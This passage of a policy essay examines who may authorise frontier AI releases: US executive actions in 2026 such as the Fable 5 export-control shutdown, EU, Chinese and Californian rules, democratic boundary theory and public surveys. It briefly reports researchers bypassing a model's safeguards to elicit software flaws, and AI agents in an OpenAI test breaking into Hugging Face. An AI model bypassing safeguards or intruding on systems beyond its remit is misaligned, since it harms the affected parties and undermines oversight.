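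The company has a better argument when no competent public body is available. Buchanan and Keohane compare institutions with feasible alternatives, and a company that publishes its reasons, accepts outside appeals and obeys independent reviewers would be much better than one that does none of these things. It might then have a provisional claim to decide on releases whose effects could still be reversed. The claim would be much weaker for a release that could kill millions, because no later appeal could undo the deaths. It would also last only until a public body could take over, and the company could not fairly rely on the absence of such a body while working to prevent its creation.

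## How governments have used the power to approve releases

No American government is known to have forced a frontier model off the market before 2026. That year the Trump administration, which had promised to free AI companies from regulation, delayed or withdrew models made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Its record is the best evidence so far of what happens when public officials rather than company executives make the final decision on a release.

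### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company gave access only to selected organisations, and when it wanted to add more, the White House refused. Congress had passed no law requiring companies to ask for such permission, so the refusal depended on the government's influence over Anthropic, and the company had no formal decision to appeal against.

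Officials then considered making reviews routine. According to Rasser, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said in May that the White House was studying a security review before release, and compared it to the FDA's approval of drugs. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to a reported plan to let the National Security Agency (NSA) and another security office see frontier models first. It thought this would in effect require government approval for each release.

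Trump planned to sign an AI executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The original draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model, and companies had pushed for less time (Free Malaysia Today, *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*, 2026). The version Trump signed on 2 June gave it 30 days.

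*Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, is narrower than many summaries of it suggest. It required agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyber operations. A developer could then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore come before the first outside customers get the model, which may be well before its public release.

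Trump added that this part of the order did not authorise compulsory licensing, and that the order gave nobody rights they could enforce against the government. A developer could refuse to take part, but one that took part could not rely on the order in court if officials kept its model for 60 days.

The order also covers only some dangers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as whether models act on human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. If the accident in the example release had nothing to do with hacking, the model might never qualify for review. The paper adds that 30 days may be too short to find some risks, and that storing sensitive details of many models on federal systems would give attackers a new target.

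### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that both models were now subject to export controls, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Foreign nationals could not use them, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

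Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

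The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Rasser recounts that Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury secretary. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, reported that the White House was worried about China gaining access. According to the Atlantic Council, an anonymous White House official told Politico that the government had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and had turned to export controls only as "a last resort".

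Anthropic replied that the researchers had found nothing unusual. Its report *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and the report says every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders could check it on other companies' models. The Atlantic Council reports that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

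The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its rules on "deemed exports", which treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Lawyers disagree about whether these rules cover someone typing questions into a model on American servers, because the software never leaves the country. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the directive the first known use of export controls of its kind.

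Challenging the directive was also difficult. Congress has exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from most of the judicial review that agencies ordinarily face, so a challenger usually has to show that the department exceeded its powers or broke the constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, brought such a challenge on 23 June. According to Rasser, the company argued that the directive "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance.

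Anthropic negotiated, and on 26 June Lutnick allowed it to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter described by Fortune (2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also stops more harmless requests.

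In the example release, where the yearly risk of the accident is 1 in 10,000, taking the model offline for 18 days avoids about a 1 in 200,000 chance of the accident, or 0.005 expected deaths. Such a short shutdown is therefore worth the disruption to users mainly if the true risk is much higher than the developer believes, or if the model is much safer when it returns. Fable 5 returned with one weakness repaired, which Anthropic described as minor.

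### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. The company had planned a general launch, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news" on social media. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

No law required OpenAI to wait, and the government issued no order that it could appeal. The government's exact role is uncertain. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) summarises press reports that the administration asked OpenAI to limit access to an approved group, which suggests that officials cleared customers one by one. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. Either way, officials influenced who could use a commercial product without publishing any criteria.

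Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI had good reason to comply after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. He thinks the export controls made the voluntary framework voluntary in name only. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes the request to OpenAI to show that the government was adopting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

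### The framework nobody may read

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration had met its 1 August deadline for the framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of a preview. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covered.

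Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to do well on them, and attackers could learn which capabilities worried the agency. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government has long kept its methods secret while publishing the rules. Export controls on encryption, for example, specified the key length that required a licence, so a company could work out its obligations without knowing how officials assessed its product.

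De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. She asks whether the review is a process or just a "reservation of discretion". To find out, she would ask which models it covers, how long it lasts, who gets early access and why, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn. She observes that roughly 100 organisations had access to restricted models under unpublished criteria. The administration had also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models for the Commerce Department, to stop publishing its assessments.

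She suggests using computing power as a first screen, because a developer knows it before training ends. The usual American threshold is 10²⁶ operations. But a developer can stay under the threshold by using more efficient methods, and later training can make a model more dangerous without pushing it over. She therefore also suggests testing what models can do.

De Mooy would also let a developer release its model if the review period ends without a decision. This rule would stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely, but like the American drug law of 1938, it would favour release whenever the evidence was unclear. The rule is better suited to models the developer can withdraw than to models whose parameters it plans to publish.

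### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump. They agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety, but each company decides on its own releases. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to practise "self-policing" and sees AI as critical to global competition and the stock market.

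Officials and the companies made the accord more specific on 3 December by agreeing on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. Each will also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. These dates make it easier to notice when a company does nothing. But the auditor works for the company it checks, and nobody outside the company gains a right to challenge a release.

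### Competence, consistency and abuse

The administration had some reason to worry about models that can hack. In July, agents in an OpenAI test that used a version of GPT-5.6 broke into Hugging Face. But the government's review had covered only who could use the model after its release, not the risk from tests inside OpenAI.

Their handling of Fable 5 is harder to defend. Government testers had examined its safeguards before launch, so the Commerce Department could have asked them to check Amazon's findings before ordering the shutdown. Rasser says it remains unclear whether anyone independent checked them first. According to Anthropic, researchers at the department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation later agreed that both the old safeguards and the new ones were extraordinarily strong.

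Officials may have known something they could not disclose. They may also have thought it safer to shut Fable 5 off first and investigate afterwards, which is sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic. That defence would be stronger if they had treated other models the same way, but GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though, according to Anthropic, it could do what had alarmed officials about Fable 5.

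The government was also inconsistent in other ways. In February, White House officials told the leader of Utah's Senate that a state bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans was "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Four months later, the administration took much stronger action against Anthropic without a new law. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, but the Commerce Department had an agreement to test the company's models and later treated them as too valuable or too dangerous for foreigners.

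Conner calls the June directive a stark contradiction of the executive order. It was one politically, but whether it was one legally is less clear. Trump's promise not to create a licensing system applied only to the order's section on frontier models, and another section preserved agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore demand an export licence without breaching the order, if export law allowed it. A company that relied on the promise would still have been badly misled. Lutnick later said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

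There is no proof that anyone abused the power, but there was a motive and an opportunity. The Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of the company's models, and a senior Pentagon official had publicly called Amodei a liar with "a god-complex". Conner warns that a president could secretly give one party's campaign early access to a model and refuse it to the other, or delay a company that competes with one in which his family has invested. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against a personal vendetta, but it does not show that officials treated the two companies alike, because Anthropic received an order.

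Three interventions against two companies are too few to show how often officials would misuse such a power. Even if officials had acted properly all three times, and the cases were independent, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on how often they act improperly would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). All three cases also involved the same administration. Nobody has published what the government found when it examined GPT-5.6, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 12-day delay prevented an attack or achieved nothing.

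### Authority or only power

An elected government seems accountable to the public in a way that the five executives are not, because voters can remove a government but cannot remove Altman or Amodei. Voters chose Trump and could punish his party, and in November 2026 they gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress. In one exit poll, 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

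An election gives the winner an office, but the law determines what its holder may decide. A popular mayor who thinks a shop's ladders are dangerous cannot order the shop to stop selling them unless a law allows it. If the 2018 Act covers hosted models, the Commerce Department had the authority to restrict Fable 5, even if it used that authority badly. Otherwise, Lutnick had no more right than Amazon to take the model offline.

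The limited launch of GPT-5.6 is a different case because officials, like anyone else, may ask a company to wait. Their request leaves the decision with the company only if the company can safely refuse. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private firms but may not coerce them into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. The case was about speech, but part of its reasoning applies to AI releases. An official who uses threats to get what she could not lawfully order evades the limits that voters and legislators put on her. It is uncertain whether OpenAI faced a threat. Nobody has reported an explicit one, but the company knew that the government had shut down a rival's product two weeks earlier.

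The administration's best defence is that there was no time for anything more formal. Congress is slow, and a model that can attack hospitals and banks may arrive before any law about it. Conner himself accepts that the government may need to act against a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. An emergency can excuse a few weeks of improvising, as the blizzard excused Feinberg's hiker, but it is a much weaker excuse for a framework that officials had two months to write and then kept secret.

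Informal pressure to delay a release is also easier to justify than informal approval, because a delay exposes nobody to a new danger from the model. Authorising a release partly means taking responsibility for it, but informal approval can let both the company and the government avoid doing so. Suppose the example release goes ahead after informal approval like that given to GPT-5.6, and 1,000 people die. The company can say that the government cleared the model, while the government can say that it runs no licensing system and that the company chose to launch.

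The US government had a better claim than the AI companies to set rules for everyone, because it answers to voters and can ask Congress for a law. But it published no such rules for most of 2026, and its actions against OpenAI look more like an exercise of power than of authority.

### Brussels and Beijing

The European Union and China have both set out their powers in published rules. The EU's AI Act does not require a company to get approval before it releases a general-purpose model. But if the model might pose a systemic risk, the company must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

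The Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can evaluate a model, demand safeguards, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in Europe. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

An elected parliament and the governments of the member states adopted the Act, so the Commission can show where its authority comes from much more easily than the officials who phoned OpenAI. The Act's main weakness is that an order to withdraw a model, like an appeal after a release, may come too late. The power is also too new to judge how well officials use it, so the EU's example is evidence only about how to write such rules.

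China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a service able to influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The rules do not apply to models used only within a company or to services not offered to the public in mainland China.

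China's experience counts against the claim that requiring approval before launch would cripple an AI industry. Rasser, who worries about American competitiveness, thinks Chinese companies' models may not be far behind the leading American ones. China's experience is weaker evidence that approval makes AI safe, because the assessments deal largely with what a chatbot says, and a model that answers political questions perfectly could still help someone attack a power station. A technical standard issued in 2024 lists 31 risks to test for, and puts content that violates "core socialist values" first.

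China's regulators meet several of De Mooy's demands, since companies know that they must file and roughly what the tests cover. But citizens cannot vote out the people who made the rules, so Cordelli and other democratic theorists would deny that even clear rules confer authority. By contrast, American voters could remove the president but could not read his framework.

### California and the new Congress

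California proposed a more formal emergency power in a report on 18 November. Four experts advised on the report, which Governor Gavin Newsom presented as an answer to federal inaction. According to the governor's official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

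The testers would be the private bodies provided for in SB 813, which Newsom and the legislature had already enacted. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license these bodies and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence. The state might also choose which body examined each company. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they can keep working with them. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days.

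When Anthropic shut off Fable 5, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. It has since sent members of Congress a draft bill that would create such a process, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The table compares Anthropic's and California's proposals with the June directive and the EU's rules. The details of California's proposal come from UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

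| | Who can stop a model | What they must show | When courts are involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| June directive | Commerce Department | No published test | Afterwards, on narrow grounds |
| EU's AI Act | European Commission | That the step is necessary and appropriate under the Act | Afterwards |
| California's report | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Afterwards, though a court can suspend the order |
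| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model | Before the order |

California would let officials act before they have to defend the decision, using the least restrictive measure that removes the danger. Anthropic's bill would make them persuade a judge first, which protects companies better but could delay action by hours or days while an attack spreads. The bill would also stop every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. That would prevent contradictory orders like those of 2026, but it would leave nobody to act if the department were too cautious or too friendly with the industry.

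The Atlantic Council proposes requiring a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before any emergency order. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless officials had new evidence. The time limit would not have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown, which ended well before 30 days. The written finding could have made more difference, because Anthropic would have known from the start what it had to answer. The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop telling the government about weaknesses if their reports can trigger a shutdown, as Amazon's did.

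None of these emergency powers would settle whether the example release should go ahead. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident in the next year is hardly an imminent catastrophe, and a judge might not call it a foreseeable, near-term risk, although 1,000 deaths are far above Anthropic's threshold. Whether the public should accept a risk of that size would depend on California's baseline standards, and on whether legislators set a risk limit in them or left that to the auditors.

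Newsom's recommendations have no legal force, and legislators could not introduce bills based on them until 7 December. Congress might also override them. The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July. It would require the largest developers to publish risk-management plans, undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors' summary of the bill does not mention government approval of releases.

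As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in these areas. A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would go further by freezing state AI laws for three years. On 19 November, a day after California published its report, Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsors, set out a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand. If Congress passed the original clause, California might lose its audits and incident reports, even though it has a published plan for stopping a dangerous model and the federal government does not.

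Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, so supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Without a new law, the executive order, the unpublished framework and the disputed reading of export law will remain the federal government's main means of controlling releases.

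## Which public counts, and what it says it wants

If Congress passed a law on AI releases, it would act for Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the world's population. If an American company made the example release and the accident happened, on average about 958 of the 1,000 people killed would live outside the United States, and few of them would have been able to vote for the Congress that accepted the risk.

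In philosophy, the boundary problem is the question of who belongs to the deciding public. A vote can't settle it, because somebody must first decide who may vote. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, notes that every notion of democracy refers to a people who govern themselves, but that the classic works on democracy contain surprisingly little about who those people are.

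### Everyone affected or everyone bound

One answer, the all-affected principle, is that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates this with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms. The countries with worse storms have no democratic way to influence him, so they send spies and soldiers. People endangered by a foreign company's AI release similarly lack a democratic way to influence that company.

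The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the principle was probably the best general rule available, but he applied it only to governments and worried about its implications. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in American elections. Dahl considered this absurd, but Fung and Gray suggest that such implications may be an advantage when so many problems cross borders.

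The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle has to include everyone a decision might affect. Who is actually affected depends on what the voters choose, so it can't be used to decide who votes. The example release endangers nobody if the executives cancel it, and if they go ahead, it will probably kill nobody and no one can name the possible victims in advance. On Goodin's version, all 8 billion people should therefore have a say.

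The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people who are subject to a decision. The philosopher Laura Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?* (2024), distinguishes two versions. You may be subject to a decision because someone threatens you to make you comply, or because whoever made it claims the authority to tell you what to do. Neither is true of a teacher in Kenya in the case of the example release, so on both versions she has no claim to a say in it, although it could kill her. She would have a better claim to a say in an order like the one on Fable 5, which barred foreigners from using the model. It would be odd to give her a say in whether she may use a model but not in whether it may endanger her.

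Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in the best version of the all-subjected principle and suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle. The all-subjected principle would not keep decisions within national borders anyway. In his chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin points out that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for terrorism or for counterfeiting their currency, so many foreigners are already subject to those states' laws.

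Goodin thinks borders once made sense because people mostly dealt with their neighbours. Living nearby was a good sign of what mattered, which was how often, how deeply, how certainly and over how many things people affected one another. Living nearby is not a sign of who is at risk from an AI model. But by those four measures, a single release with a 1 in 80 billion chance of killing the Kenyan teacher gives her only a slight claim to a say. She has a much stronger claim to a say over a series of ever more capable models that also affect her work, her bank and her hospital.

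Being affected does not always entitle people to a say. Robert Nozick observed that a woman's choice of whom to marry deeply affects the suitors she rejects, but they get no vote. Valentini concludes that other people's interests usually affect how someone should decide, not who should decide. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* similarly objects that arguments for global democracy do not properly specify what is wrong with being affected.

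The objection is weaker when the effect is a danger, because people plausibly have a right not to have their lives put at risk without good reason, while a rejected suitor has no right to be married. So the all-affected principle is more convincing if it covers only serious dangers. A hospital patient whose records the new model could help to steal would then have a claim to a say, but a rival company that would only lose customers to it would not.

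People may also disagree about how much say each person should have. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss giving people more voting weight on decisions that affect them more. Everyone faces the same danger from the example release, so weighting votes by danger would give all 8 billion people equal votes. Weighting them by everything at stake would give more weight to a patient who needs the model's help to find a cure.

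People can demand only as much say in a decision as it is feasible to give them. Valentini, an Italian who lived in Britain, was more troubled by being excluded from the 2016 Brexit referendum than from that year's American presidential election, though she thinks the election affected her more. One reason is that Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, whereas nobody could run an American election for the whole world. By the same reasoning, nobody wrongs the Kenyan teacher by failing to hold a world election on the example release. But a government or company may wrong her if it denies her a smaller influence that it could easily give.

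### Who could speak for people abroad

The political theorist Sarah Song argues that the territorial state is the proper boundary of a democracy, because states protect the rights that make citizens political equals, and because citizens who share a state are more likely to trust one another enough to accept losing a vote. These are good reasons to keep legislatures national, but they don't justify ignoring the people abroad whom a legislature's decisions endanger.

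Environmental law already gives foreigners some influence short of a vote. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country that plans a project likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border must notify the country at risk and give the public there the same opportunity to comment as its own public. It must take the comments into account, but it still makes the decision. The convention binds mostly European countries and covers projects such as power stations and pipelines, not software. A similar treaty on AI could let the Kenyan teacher's government see a risk assessment and object before a release.

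The United Nations represents more of the people at risk than any other body, but it has no power to approve a release. Every state has one vote in its General Assembly, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The assembly can recommend limits on AI but can't impose them on a company. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, can each veto them. Many member governments also represent people who had no real chance to elect them.

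*Global democracy* (Goodin 2010) has a more modest aim than a world election. Goodin recalls that mass voting came late in the history of national democracies. Earlier steps limited the ruler's arbitrary power and made him answer to a few other people, and that group then almost always grew. If AI follows the same pattern, a treaty that makes companies answer to a dozen governments could be a useful start. But Goodin's later chapter gives a reason for caution, since middle-class Britons who won the vote in the nineteenth century were not eager to share it with the poor.

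A national legislature can represent people who never use AI, because they vote in the same elections as everyone else. A company that consults only its customers leaves these people out. Abiri's proposal for a public AI constitution would include them by involving citizens generally. But each constitution would cover one jurisdiction, so it would do little for people abroad whom a model endangers.

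### People who do not exist yet

Future generations have little at stake in the example accident, which would kill 1,000 people and leave humanity otherwise unharmed. Extinction, however, would prevent them from ever existing. Some philosophers think that people who never exist can't be wronged, while others think that preventing all those lives would be the greatest loss of all. On either view, people alive now have to decide how much weight to give future people, without being able to ask them whether they agree.

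A few countries have appointed someone to speak for future generations. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for this in 2001, who could delay a bill by asking for time to comment on it. Parliament let the post lapse in 2006, partly because members thought it had too much power. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016. The Welsh commissioner can review how public bodies treat the long term and make recommendations, but can't block their decisions. These offices can make a government consider the future, but they can't accept a risk on behalf of future people, because those people didn't appoint them and can't dismiss them.

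### What people say in surveys

Polls can at least show what some of the people now at risk want. In autumn 2024, two British research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel. According to *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025), 58 per cent thought that both an independent regulator and AI companies should be responsible for making sure AI is used safely. People aged 18 to 44 leaned towards the companies and those over 55 towards regulators. More than 75 per cent thought it very important that government or regulators, not just private companies, have a range of safety powers.

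In the same survey, nearly nine in ten people thought it important for the government or regulators to have the power to halt the use of AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*. This supports giving them that power, but it doesn't show that people want an official to approve every release beforehand. The survey also found that 72 per cent would be more comfortable with AI if it were governed by laws and regulation, up from 62 per cent two years earlier. NatCen, the research organisation whose panel took part, found this view across the political spectrum.

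American surveys show similar support for rules. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between two policies. Eighty per cent preferred to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred to develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules. This question gives better evidence than one that mentions no trade-off, because respondents could choose the rules only by accepting slower development.

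Most Americans, however, doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and reported in April 2025 that 58 per cent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 per cent worried more that it would go too far. But 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had as little in companies to develop it responsibly.

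In Britain, too, wanting the state to control AI does not mean trusting the state. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports a poll of more than 2,000 adults for the innovation charity Nesta, in which only 40 per cent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. Many wanted the public to have more say in decisions.

In spring 2025 Pew also asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries which governments they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. The United States and China have the most control over frontier developers, but they are less trusted abroad than the European Union, which has few such developers.

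Campaigners have asked the public more directly about approving releases. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, commissioned a British poll from YouGov. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 71 per cent supported a licensing regime and 73 per cent favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence. YouGov is a reputable pollster, but a campaign group chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publicise.

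### How much risk people would accept

None of these polls asked people how large a chance of disaster they would accept, and it may be hard to infer this from their behaviour. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the accident rates and benefits of various activities, and inferred that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. If he was right, we can infer very little from a person's eager use of a chatbot about how much danger they would accept from other people's chatbots.

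Starr assumed that people accept the risks they live with. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues tested this by asking 76 people in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies. The respondents thought many of these should be safer than they were, so people can put up with a risk without accepting it. Neither study provides a limit for AI risk, and a small group in Oregon could not set one for the world.

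The wording of a question can change the answer a great deal. In an American experiment published in 1941, 62 per cent of one group said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent of another group said it should forbid them, although the two have the same effect. A poll that asks whether the government should "forbid" the example release might therefore find less support for stopping it than one that asks whether the government should "allow" it.

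The information included in a question matters just as much. In a 2019 study, the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody. Fewer than a quarter thought the step from 80 per cent to extinction was worse than the step from no deaths to 80 per cent. Among people told that humanity would otherwise have a long and extremely good future, about three quarters did. Both groups may have answered sincerely, but a government would reach a different policy depending on which figure it relied on.

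Questions can also combine two opinions. In the Nesta poll, 41 per cent believed that AI is dangerous and should not be used in the public sector. If the pollsters presented this as a single statement, someone who thinks AI is dangerous but worth using with care could not answer accurately.

### Why a survey is not permission

Even a perfectly worded poll would not amount to consent, because a respondent in Leeds can't accept a risk on behalf of a teacher in Kenya, or even on behalf of her neighbour.

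A poll also does not authorise anyone to decide. People who authorise something know that they are doing so, and their decision determines what someone else may do. The 3,513 people in the British survey gave opinions on eight uses of AI, such as assessing cancer risk and driving cars, but nobody told them that their answers would permit or prevent a release. They also had no chance to question an expert or hear the other side. The same applies to polls that favour stopping AI. If 73 per cent of Britons want to halt superintelligence, Parliament has a reason to consider a ban, but it would still have to pass one.

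Britain shows how little such support binds a government. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*). In December 2025, another Ada Lovelace Institute poll found 89 per cent support for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers (CIR Magazine, *Public support independent AI regulation*). The results came a day after the technology minister had effectively dismissed a general AI bill for the foreseeable future (Hersey, 2025, *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*). The minister had the authority to do this against majority opinion.

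Surveys can still make it hard to believe a company that claims the public has already accepted its risks. A referendum would have more authority, and the South African columnist Steven Boykey Sidley calls for a vote on AI in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, but admits he has "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper". A question about AI in general would authorise too much, and voters would tire of voting on every model.

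### The Cambridge review board

A small group of ordinary people can study a question longer than voters or survey respondents can. In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists join genes from different organisms. Some biologists feared an altered microbe could escape and cause disease, while others thought the danger was slight. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, brought the dispute before the city council. After public hearings, the council called in July for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, and later extended the moratorium.

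The city manager appointed a review board of residents, none of whom did this kind of research. A former mayor who ran a heating-oil business chaired it, and the other members included a nun who worked in a hospital, a structural engineer, a doctor and a university teacher of urban policy. For about four months they heard from scientists on both sides and from federal health officials. They also held a kind of mock trial in which the scientists argued against one another.

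In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the federal guidelines, with extra safeguards. These included better training for staff, checks on whether altered organisms could survive outside the laboratory, and a city committee to oversee the work. In February the council turned the recommendations into a local law. It also banned the most dangerous class of experiments, which required the highest level of containment.

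The case is good evidence that people without specialist training can understand a technical dispute well enough to make a sensible decision. The members asked whether the safeguards were adequate and what was missing, rather than trying to calculate the chance of an epidemic. But it is only one case, and the city manager chose the members himself. A manager who wanted a particular answer could have chosen people likely to give it.

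The board's work also had the authority of an elected council, which had asked for the board's advice and made the law itself. That authority ended at the city limits, but a microbe could have crossed the river to Boston, whose residents had no vote in Cambridge. The risks of an AI model can likewise reach people who have no vote where its release is authorised, on a much larger scale.

### How much power a consultation hands over

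More recent bodies often choose their members by lottery. In a citizens' assembly, a group that roughly reflects the population hears evidence, discusses it and makes recommendations. In 2024, for example, 60 randomly chosen people in Belgium spent three weekends discussing what the European Union should do about AI.

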